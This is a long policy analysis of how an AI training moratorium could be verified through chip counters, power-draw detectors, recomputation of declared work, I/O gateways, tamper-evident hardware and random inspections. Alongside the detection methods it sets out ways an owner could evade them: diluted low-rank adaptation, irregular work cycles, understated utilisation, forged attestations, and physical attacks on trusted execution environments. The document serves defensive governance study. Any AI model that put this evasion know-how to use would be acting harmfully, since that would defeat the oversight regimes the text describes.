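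Diluted low-rank adaptation was the hardest disguise to detect. Low-rank adaptation trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and the evader dilutes it by hiding the updates among long stretches of ordinary inference. This is a poor way to build a large new model from scratch, so the worst detection results may matter less for a moratorium than they appear to. Training spread over two to eight GPUs was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better. A forbidden run would need thousands of chips, but nobody has tested the detection method at that scale.

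Training is hard to disguise as inference because it takes about three times as much computation for each piece of text. An evader can spread the extra energy this requires over time but can't eliminate it.

The results assume that the readings are genuine. Ansari points out that the H100's more detailed counters can track FLOP and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. An owner who controls the software could report readings from a day when the chip did no prohibited training. Rahman and Tajdari's method would therefore need protected counters, signed readings and a secure start-up for the monitoring program.

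An inspector can avoid this problem by attaching their own probe to the power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not among the examples used to develop the method.

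They also tested four ways to disguise training. Their detector caught at least 99% of training under three of them, even when it had no earlier examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth, diluted low-rank adaptation, only 48–88% of the time, but this rose to at least 98% when they added a test for the brief dip in power as the weights change.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. If disguising a full-scale run slowed it by 69%, a violator would need about 94,000 chips instead of 29,000. The extra chips would make the run more expensive and easier to find through random checks.

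Metering a whole building's power would be far simpler than installing a probe on every chip. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a program that tracks this cycle even when its speed drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

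A violator could hide training from the program in up to 73% of five-minute periods by greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, varying the work this way roughly doubled to quadrupled the computation needed to train a model equally well. These detection rates come from simulated power readings. Other machinery in a real building might have a similar repeating pattern of power use, and a large enough battery could smooth out the pattern that training produces.

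### Comparing the work with the declaration

The classifiers above learn to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. To evade it, a violator has to imitate the declared work closely, which is harder than just making training look like something else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current on one H200. The declared activity was answering prompts with a small language model, plus idle time. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training under every disguise tested, though it had been given no examples of training. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within the declared activity. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

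The method depends heavily on the inspector's initial recording of declared work. If the recording leaves out something the owner is allowed to do, the alarm will go off almost constantly, and the inspector will notice. If the owner runs some training during the recording, the detector may treat training as normal. When 18 five-second stretches of training were added to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector could no longer detect the best-hidden training run, and it raised no extra alarms on honest work.

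Inspectors can test the detector by running known training from time to time, but the test has to resemble the hidden work closely. A test with undisguised training would have missed the problem here, because the detector still caught more than 99% of such training. Inspectors also need to watch the original recording and repeat it on several days. A detector based on only four minutes of one day's work wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

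A company that serves many models would have far more to declare than Kimpson's single small model required, and nobody has shown how quickly the number of recordings would grow.

### Recomputing declared work

An inspector can check inference by rerunning a sample of it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system for detecting model theft, but it would also suit a treaty. The company logs every input and output, the versions of the model and code, and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. A separate server then reruns a random selection of the logged inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs.

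Honest repeats of the same work don't match exactly. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and small rounding differences can change a token when the chip handles a different number of requests at once. *MarginGate* (2026) found that this changed 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens in two sizes of Meta's Llama model. At 0.5%, a 1,000-token answer has a 99% chance of differing somewhere, and everything after the first difference may differ too. A verifier who required identical answers of that length would therefore wrongly accuse almost every honest operator.

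*DiFR* (2025) offers two ways around this. One compares tokens and reliably detects a wrongly configured model using a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, with no changes to ordinary software. The other compares the model's internal values and can detect small deviations using as little as one token, but the company has to provide more information.

Either method has to tolerate small differences, and a violator could use that tolerance to hide a message in its answers. Only a small amount of text could be hidden this way, but that might be all the violator needs to send out.

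Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to repeat the whole computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) relies on the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal values. A customer can use this to check whether a server has substituted a substantially different model. The proposal covers only inference, so an inspector would still have to check training by re-running parts of it.

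If repeating the declared work gives the same results, that is strong evidence that the work was real. But the results would still match if the chip had also trained a forbidden model at another time.

### Recording what goes in and out

A forbidden model is of little use if neither it nor its answers can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device on every cable to the outside world. The device hashes all the data passing through and sends the inspector only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. If the inspector later challenges a record, the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that it came from declared work. By the sampling formula, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports 0.1% of the records.

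The gateway also has to block hidden messages, which a sender could encode in the timing of data packets or in header fields that can take any value. It would resend packets on its own schedule and overwrite those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Optical splitters on the fibres would let each side see what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

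Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. Storage may cost more, because a busy 100-gigabit connection carries about a petabyte a day and the owner would have to keep the data for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

The gateway can't detect forbidden work that stays inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that training's distinctive traffic passes between chips on the internal network, while traffic to the outside is modest and irregular. Recording the internal network would provide much better evidence, but Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove from the recordings that a cluster ran only its declared work. Their strongest designs would also require new hardware next to the chips.

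### Keeping the records confidential

Hashes protect the contents of a log well, though not perfectly. An inspector who had a copy of a model could hash it and learn where its owner was running it. The owner can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it, and revealing the number only during a challenge. Counters and power readings don't contain weights or data, but a rival could use them to learn when a large project begins and how many chips it uses.

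A sensitive probe can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even reconstruct users' text. A company would have good reason to object if a foreign government took 10 million readings a second from its chips. But cutting the rate to about 39,000 readings a second barely affected Gargiulo and Kulp's results, so the parties might be able to agree on a slower probe, which would probably leak less.

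Recomputation poses the hardest problem because the real model, data and code have to go into the trusted cluster. Both governments would need to inspect the cluster's hardware, guard the building and control what comes out. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The cluster can be small compared with the ones it checks, which should make it easier to guard, but it would hold some of the most valuable secrets of every company under inspection.

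### False alarms

A check that is 98% accurate can still produce more false alarms than correct ones when few of the chips checked are training. Suppose 29,000 of a country's million chips are secretly training and the rest are doing other work. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, each 30-second check would correctly flag about 28,700 chips and wrongly flag about 29,700. If the same 29,000 chips were among 50 million, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

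Repeating the checks would eliminate chance errors, but it would not help if some lawful program always looked like training. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings and found this problem. One caught all the training that ran alongside inference but flagged every recording of the model reading a prompt. The other flagged 2.4% of those recordings but missed all of the best-hidden training.

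Kimpson's own detector raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle. At a rate of one alarm per 8.8 hours, a million chips would raise 2.7 million alarms a day. The true rate is very uncertain, because the test included less than half an hour of declared inference. A large training run would affect many chips at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of chips in one place raise them together. But a routine software update would also affect many chips at once.

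Even a correct alarm may not indicate a violation. Kimpson's detector can only show that work was undeclared, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time during harmless non-AI work. A classifier can identify training, but a moratorium would allow small training runs, and a single chip looks much the same in a small run as in a large one. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions and perhaps a visit before anyone alleges a breach. For training, the next step would be to ask for the transcript.

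### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Scher and Thiergart describe checking for undeclared work by subtracting the chip-hours of all confirmed work from the total. The chip-hours left over must be too few for a violation. For a million chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden run would need 0.8% of a year's chip-hours, so the remainder must stay below that.

An owner can free up computing capacity for undeclared work by understating how efficiently the declared work ran. If a company with 120,000 chips reports 30% utilisation but secretly achieves 40%, it finishes the declared work in three-quarters of the time. The time saved is equivalent to 30,000 chips, enough for the hidden run. Recomputing a sample would confirm that the declared work was genuine, but it would not reveal the saved time unless the inspector also knew how fast the work could have run. Baker and colleagues list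 estimating the best achievable utilisation as another open problem.

Energy use seems a promising check, because every operation consumes some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

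In measurements on Nvidia A100s, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved. A cheat can choose numbers that use little energy, while the verifier has to allow for the higher figure. This leaves up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation for undeclared work. An operation on 8-bit numbers can take as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can hide about two undeclared 8-bit operations.

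The hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity and hidden work uses the other 58%. The chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so hidden work done in 8-bit can amount to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in 16-bit. A real cheat might not reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence that nothing else ran.

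The limit falls to 0.059 under the assumptions most favourable to the verifier, which include re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions. That is a large improvement but not enough for a large fleet. If the same figure held for a million chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the meter could miss enough computation to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 20 days.

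The verifier could instead try to keep the spare capacity busy. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests making chips prove that they spent more than 95% of their computation on verifiable work, or wiping their memory every few minutes so that no training run could save its progress. The post says that either measure would probably defeat current training methods, and offers a guess that finding a way around them would take at least a year. Under the 95% rule alone, a country with a million chips could still secretly use the equivalent of 50,000, unless limits on linking chips together prevented it from combining them.

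## Keeping the owner from tampering

Licences, counters and logs are only useful if the chip's owner can't alter them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated the protections of leading server processors with equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000, and nobody has shown that an AI chip could withstand a determined owner. But if inspectors can visit the chips, a moratorium may only need tampering to leave marks that someone sees before the forbidden training run ends.

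### Why the owner is a difficult adversary

Under a moratorium, the chip's owner may be the one trying to tamper with it, whereas in ordinary computer security the owner wants the machine to work as designed and keeps strangers away from it. The owner can ruin spare chips for practice, and a method that works on one may work on every chip of that model.

The owner may also have powerful help. Baker and colleagues consider a government that gets the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user to work together against the verifier. Many of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually plan for.

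Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which existing techniques can largely address. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can take chips apart and edit their circuits, but Ansari thinks it implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger is that a state plants a weakness in a whole production run.

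Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case. If the secret project needed 29,000 chips, it could spend about $34,000 to unlock each one, roughly the price of an H100. A defence that raised the cost per chip to several times that amount would probably stop the project, but a government might be willing to pay it.

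### Resistance, evidence and response

A tamper-resistant device is hard to interfere with. For example, the chip in a bank card is designed to make its secret key difficult to extract. Tamper resistance delays an attacker, but if it fails, others may not find out.

A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that somebody interfered with it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, put uniquely marked seals on containers and equipment. An inspector who returns to find a seal broken or replaced knows that somebody opened the container. The seal won't stop anyone from opening it, and gives no protection if the inspector never returns.

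A tamper-responsive device disables itself when somebody interferes with it. Many card payment terminals, for example, erase their cryptographic keys if a thief opens the casing. Such a device works without an inspector, but a false alarm can ruin it.

Ansari argues that chips under a treaty should meet the standard of nuclear safeguards, where cheating leaves evidence that can be found later. Against companies and smaller groups, it would be enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Both standards are much easier to meet than building a chip that nobody can open.

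### The chain of trust

To trust a signed report from a chip, a verifier has to trust the key, the firmware, the chip's circuits, the board around the chip and the factory that made the chip.

If the owner extracts a chip's private key, the verifier can no longer trust that chip's location checks or logs. If every chip has a different key, the damage is limited to that chip. Stealing the manufacturer's signing key would be far worse, because the thief could certify chips that don't exist.

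The firmware takes the readings and applies the rules. If an owner can run altered firmware while the chip reports the approved version, the chip will sign false readings with a genuine key. Secure boot should prevent this, but Baker and colleagues point out that firmware in effect attests to itself, so a malicious version might hide its own changes. The factory also makes some start-up code permanent, so no update can repair a flaw in it.

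If someone alters the chip's circuits, the correct firmware may run without having any effect. For example, the chip could keep working after its licence expires.

The circuit board connects the AI chip to power, to other chips and to the server's main processor and memory. An owner who tampers with the board can feed the chip false information, or forge reports about what the server is running, without altering the chip itself.

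A flaw introduced at the factory would affect every chip in the batch, and they would all pass later checks because the registry would have recorded the flawed version as genuine.

The verifier may be connected to the wrong machine even if every link is secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol for connecting to trusted execution environments. A customer can check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The protocol checks a server's software but not its location. Under a moratorium, an owner could try to have a compliant machine respond in place of one doing forbidden work, so the verifier would need separate evidence of which machine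 had responded.

### Six problems with securing AI chips

Baker and colleagues list six challenges to relying on an AI chip's built-in security. Two concern the industry's past and present performance.

Efforts to secure hardware have a mixed track record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. But Apple has made iPhones much harder to break into than they were a decade ago.

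Security practices are also weak. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and few offer more than $100,000 for a report of even a critical hardware flaw. A billion-dollar smuggling project could easily outbid them. Nvidia's GPUs lacked a separate area used only for security, which many of the interviewed experts recommended.

The other four problems are inherent in using the AI chip to check itself:

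- Better security often makes a chip slower or delays its release, and customers mostly pay for speed.
- The verifier may distrust the companies that designed and made the chip.
- The suspected violator controls the building and the network where the chip runs.
- Nobody can repair most hardware flaws after manufacture.

Replacing flawed chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has more than ten times that many H100-equivalents. They conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws that let owners get around them. This is a good reason to put some of the checking in separate devices, which a verifier could replace without replacing the AI chips, although dedicated security devices have a poor security record too.

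### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) build trusted execution environments into their server processors. Cloud companies use them to assure customers that not even the cloud company can read their data. Researchers have defeated all three in published attacks.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older memory | Under $50 |
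| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on servers with older memory | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's GPU attestation | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 |

eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the costs of the two earliest attacks, and CyberInsider gives the cost of TEE.fail. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) covers DDRop, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google.

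Both TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the server's software and brief physical access. A report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* estimates that TEE.fail takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates about 15 minutes. A burglar or a hacker would struggle to get both software control and physical access, but a data centre's owner already has them.

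The results are especially bad for a verifier because the researchers could forge evidence as well as read secrets. With TEE.fail, they produced a nonsensical attestation that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. With DDRop, they changed the record that a protected program uses to prove it started in a trusted state.

The TEE.fail researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, explained that they could break GPU attestation by attacking the server processor, because Nvidia's GPU protections rely on the Intel or AMD environment in the same server. A location check might survive this attack if the GPU signed its replies with its own key, since the researchers did not need to extract that key. But a report on which software the server was running would no longer be credible.

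Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer to another physical attack. But AMD released firmware fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access to exploit, according to its notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

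Firmware can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, because it lies in the hardware that encrypts the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX. However, the two most recent attacks also work on TDX.

The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own building and has a reputation to protect. Schneier, a security researcher, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these environments should protect against, and he is clearly right when the owner is the suspect.

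Ansari's point that physical attacks don't scale holds for editing a chip's circuits under a microscope, but less well for attacks like DDRop. At $200 a server, the parts to attack 29,000 AI chips in about 3,600 eight-chip servers would cost about $725,000. Attestations from today's server processors are therefore weak evidence when the owner is willing to cheat.

### Sealed enclosures

A flexHEG's sealed enclosure would stop the owner from reaching the connections between the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues describe an option in which the enclosure responds to an intrusion by destroying the chip, by blowing many microscopic fuses, as well as erasing the keys. Their design keeps the sensors and the response mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

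An intruder who avoided the sensors would have a working key and a chip that everybody trusted. The enclosure also has to work in much harsher conditions than a payment terminal. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat, which coolant or metal has to carry through the enclosure's walls. Fast data cables have to pass through the walls too, and each opening is another place to attack. The sensors need power during transport and storage, and designers have to decide whether a dead battery should count as an intrusion.

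Companies build physical protection when customers will pay for it. In November 2026, AMD announced processors with a protective layer of silicon bonded to the back (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). The processor won't start if anyone disturbs or removes the layer. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. These are small processors for uses such as defence and industrial equipment, and the fastest has less than a fifth of an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. The announcement is encouraging, but it does not show that anyone can protect a large AI chip this way, or that the layer would stop a state.

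### Security blocks spread across the chip

Petrie's off-switch instead leaves the chip accessible and relies on the large number of security blocks inside it. The main design also stores no secret keys in the blocks, so there would be none to steal.

If every block had the same design, a single logical flaw could defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. An auditor would have to check the whole layout for routes that let computations bypass the blocks. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing keys could unlock the chips without touching them. Petrie would limit the damage by requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

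Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers added the protections that smartcards and payment terminals use. This seems manageable, because even if each block needed four times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only about 2% of an H100's transistors.

The blocks protect only a limit on use, so a treaty that relied on usage logs would still need another way to keep the owner from falsifying them.

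### Random inspection

If a chip's secure boot is tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors examine chips at random. The sampling formula for logs also applies here, so if a country had tampered with 29,000 of its million chips, examining about 100 would probably uncover at least one of them. If inspectors recognise the signs only half the time, they would need to examine about 200.

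Some examinations destroy the chip, but destroying 100 chips at $30,000 each would cost only $3 million. Access is probably a bigger obstacle. A host government won't want foreign inspectors moving freely around its data centres, but nuclear arms inspections have addressed this concern for decades by having the host's representatives accompany the inspectors.

The owner could try to swap a tampered chip for a clean one before an inspection. Inspectors would have to choose which chips to check on the day and confirm each chip's identity, perhaps with a GPU fingerprint as well as a key.

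The hardest requirement to meet is that tampering leaves a lasting mark. DDRop demonstrated an attack that copied a protected program's memory and then restored the original data, so the program showed no sign of interference. An owner could presumably remove the attack equipment afterwards. Today's servers are therefore not reliably tamper-evident, and inspectors would need to add seals to the server cases or cameras to the rooms. Technicians often open servers for repairs, so someone would have to witness each repair and reseal the case. Otherwise, broken seals would be too common to be evidence of tampering.

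### Verifiable manufacturing

None of these defences would help if the designer or factory had built in a weakness. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examine the threats to a chip from design through fabrication and find that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend combining several and reserving the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would carry out the checks, using data-sharing methods that protect the companies' secrets.

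The most direct check, as Baker and colleagues describe it, is for a laboratory to take a random sample of finished chips, strip them layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope. The laboratory then compares the images with the layout the designer has disclosed, and checks that the layout matches the written description of what the circuits do. Companies already take chips apart to investigate failures and patent disputes, but matching the images to the description remains an open research problem. The laboratory would also have to confirm that the security circuits control the chip and are not a decoy.

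The designer would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets, at least to the third party. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designers' intellectual property, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems.

A laboratory could examine a sample of chips already in use, but it would be too late to watch them being made. If the laboratory found a weakness, the owners would have to replace the chips or rely on other kinds of evidence.

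### Backdoors and bypasses

The host of the chips worries that a chip or monitoring device has a hidden backdoor that would let the other side spy on the host or shut down its chips. The verifier worries about a hidden bypass that lets a chip pass every check while breaking the rules.

In a treaty between the United States and China, each government would have both fears. Chinese officials have already alleged that Nvidia's H20 has a backdoor. They would also have reason to suspect that American-designed chips in American data centres had a bypass known only to the US government. American officials would suspect that Huawei's chips in China had one known only to the Chinese government.

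Nvidia objects to remote controls of any kind. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes for the company that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and points out that medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems depend on these GPUs. A foreign government has little way to check that the GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM Research, describes the protections in Nvidia's GPUs as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

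Both sides would find separate monitoring devices easier to trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties use the same simple, open design and perhaps develop it together. The host would scan the devices before installing them and take a random sample apart. The verifier would put the devices in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect some of the enclosures later. The devices' software could also be much smaller than an ordinary operating system. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some programs that isolate tasks from each other have only tens of thousands of lines.

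Sampling protects the verifier better than the host. A violator needs a bypass on thousands of chips, so a modest sample will probably include a chip that has one. But a spy may need only one compromised device in the right building. If the host takes apart 100 of 10,000 devices, it has a 1% chance of picking the one with a backdoor. The host would therefore have to scan every device and restrict what the devices can send.

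A mechanism that outsiders can reach is also a target for third-party hackers. A hacker who took over a licensing system could disable a country's chips, and one who took over a monitoring network could learn what the country's AI companies were doing. Baker and colleagues suggest physically limiting how much data monitoring devices can send and, in many cases, disconnecting them from the internet. Disconnecting them would also make it hard for the verifier to send a harmful command to many devices at once.

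A disconnected device can't answer a timed location check, and somebody has to deliver its security updates by hand. The parties could use separate hardware for location checks and monitoring. A small circuit with its own key could answer the location checks and do nothing else, while the monitoring devices stayed offline. A hacker who got into the circuit might then falsify a location but could not stop a chip or read its data.

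### When tamper evidence is enough

Tamper evidence can stop a forbidden training run only if somebody sees it in time:

time between inspections + time to confirm a finding + time to respond < length of the run

The length of the run depends on how many chips the owner has tampered with. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, under the same assumptions as before. The table shows the worst case, in which the owner breaks the seals and starts the run just after an inspection.

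| Chips tampered with | Length of the run | Time left if inspections are 30 days apart | Time left if they are 90 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 1,000 days | 970 days | 910 days |
| 29,000 | 100 days | 70 days | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | None | None |
| 290,000 | 10 days | None | None |

Monthly inspections would leave more than two months to respond to a hidden run on 29,000 chips. Quarterly inspections would leave ten days, which is probably too short for two governments to agree on what a broken seal means. Against 100,000 chips, inspections every two weeks would leave about 15 days. If the ceiling were 10^25 FLOP, runs would take a tenth as long, and 29,000 chips could finish one in ten days.

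A violator who uses more chips finishes sooner but is easier to find. In a country with a million chips, inspectors need to examine about 100 random chips to find a violation involving 29,000, but only about 30 to find one involving 100,000. Examining 100 every two weeks would cover both cases and use about 2,600 chips a year. Even if every examination destroyed a $30,000 chip, the chips would cost less than $80 million a year.

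Knowing the inspection dates in advance would not help the owner much, because a seal broken earlier would still be broken when the inspectors arrived. Pausing the training run before a visit would not help either, though it would fool an inspector who looked only at what the chips were doing that day. But the owner must not know which chips the inspectors will choose.

No realistic schedule would be fast enough if a government turned most of its chips to a forbidden run, since a million chips could finish it in three days. Such a run would be hard to hide, though, because the AI services running on those chips would slow down or stop. If the government didn't care about secrecy, only chips that resisted tampering or disabled themselves could stop the run.

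Evidence that comes too late still has some value. It could justify sanctions or release the other parties from their own limits, and expecting to be caught might deter a government from cheating. But the forbidden model would already exist, and the government could copy it to places that inspectors don't know about.

Tamper evidence is also useless on chips that inspectors can't find, such as smuggled ones, because no inspector will see the broken seal. A registered chip's disappearance would alert inspectors, but only a tamper-responsive enclosure or an off-switch that the new owner can't defeat would keep the chip from working.

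## What has been built and how long the rest would take

Nvidia sells chips that can attest to their firmware and offers free software that helps customers report where their chips are. But no AI chip on sale appears to have a flexHEG's sealed enclosure or an off-switch spread through its circuits. Designing such chips and deploying them widely would probably take until the 2030s, so a moratorium that began sooner would have to rely on inspectors, location checks and devices attached to existing chips.

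### How far each mechanism has got

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates how close 20 hardware mechanisms are to routine use, on a scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear path to a product. The table lists these ratings alongside the evidence from deployments and experiments.

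| Evidence of working | Mechanism | What exists | Readiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Physical inspection | Nvidia's visits to customers' sites | Currently deployable |
| Deployed | Firmware attestation | Daily checks on Nvidia's newer chips | Near-term for commercial use; requires R&D to resist a state |
| Demonstrated on real chips | Ping-based location checks | Demonstrations on H100s | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
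| Demonstrated on real chips | Telling training from other work | Tests on one to eight GPUs | Currently deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion |
| Demonstrated on real chips | Chip fingerprints | A test on 24 H200s | Not rated separately |
| Prototyped in software | Detecting training from a building's power use | Tests on simulated readings | Near-term |
| On paper | Chip registry | Companies' separate sales records | Near-term |
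| On paper | Training transcripts | Outline of a protocol | Requires R&D |
| On paper | Usage licences and off-switches for AI chips | Firmware and circuit designs | Requires R&D |
| On paper | FlexHEG | Engineering reports | Requires R&D |
| On paper | Limits on linking, built into chips | Proposals for fixed pods | Speculative |
| On paper | Training runs that several governments must sign for | General idea | Speculative |

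Ansari derived the ratings from published papers and took the more cautious view where they disagreed. Some ratings already look too low. According to the taxonomy, nobody had systematically tested training detectors against deliberate evasion, or published false alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments with 20 families of disguise fill much of the first gap, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulations fill part of the second.

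Attestation works well for a cloud company that wants to assure its customers, but the TEE.fail attack showed that a hostile owner can forge the evidence. That is why its rating is split, and why its commercial success could mislead people more than that of any other mechanism.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a deployed on-chip monitoring system for AI chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in 2026.

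The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia says the agent sends readings, including the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and errors, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees the results grouped by site on a dashboard. The agent can't change the chips' settings, so the system verifies but doesn't enforce.

The service also checks the firmware. Each GPU measures its own configuration and signs the measurements, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can send readings but not attestations. The H200s that Nvidia has lawfully sold to China would therefore get no integrity check even if their owners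 enrolled them.

It is less clear how the service establishes location. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* cites people familiar with the feature, who said it could indicate which country a chip was in. They described an optional software update that would use signal delays and the GPU's confidential computing functions, its version of a trusted execution environment. Nvidia had shown the feature privately but not released it.

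The public documentation mostly describes a label called a compute zone, which groups servers at the same physical or cloud site. The operator can enter this label when enrolling a server and overwrite it later, according to *Usage*, Nvidia's guide to the agent. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the label has come from the operator's agent, and users can no longer assign it in the service's interface. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes also list separate fields for location, so the label may not be the only evidence of location. If it were, the system would be an automated version of the owner's certificate.

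#### Whether it resists a dishonest owner

As designed, Nvidia's agent does not prevent an owner from hiding chips. The owner controls the server on which the agent runs, and Nvidia's guide gives the commands for stopping and unenrolling the agent, after which it sends no more data. These commands are sensible for a customer who is retiring a machine. But an owner could also enrol 10,000 chips and leave another 29,000 off the list, and the dashboard would look normal. Nvidia could discover the gap only by comparing enrolments with its sales records or visiting the site.

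Nvidia can cryptographically sign an inventory report, which lets a third party confirm that Nvidia issued the report and that no one has altered it since. Signing doesn't correct a false site label supplied by the owner.

Because the agent's code is public, an owner could presumably also alter it to send invented temperatures or utilisation figures. The GPU's signature makes the firmware check harder to fake, but passing that check doesn't prove where the chip is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that an attacker with enough resources could fake a chip's location.

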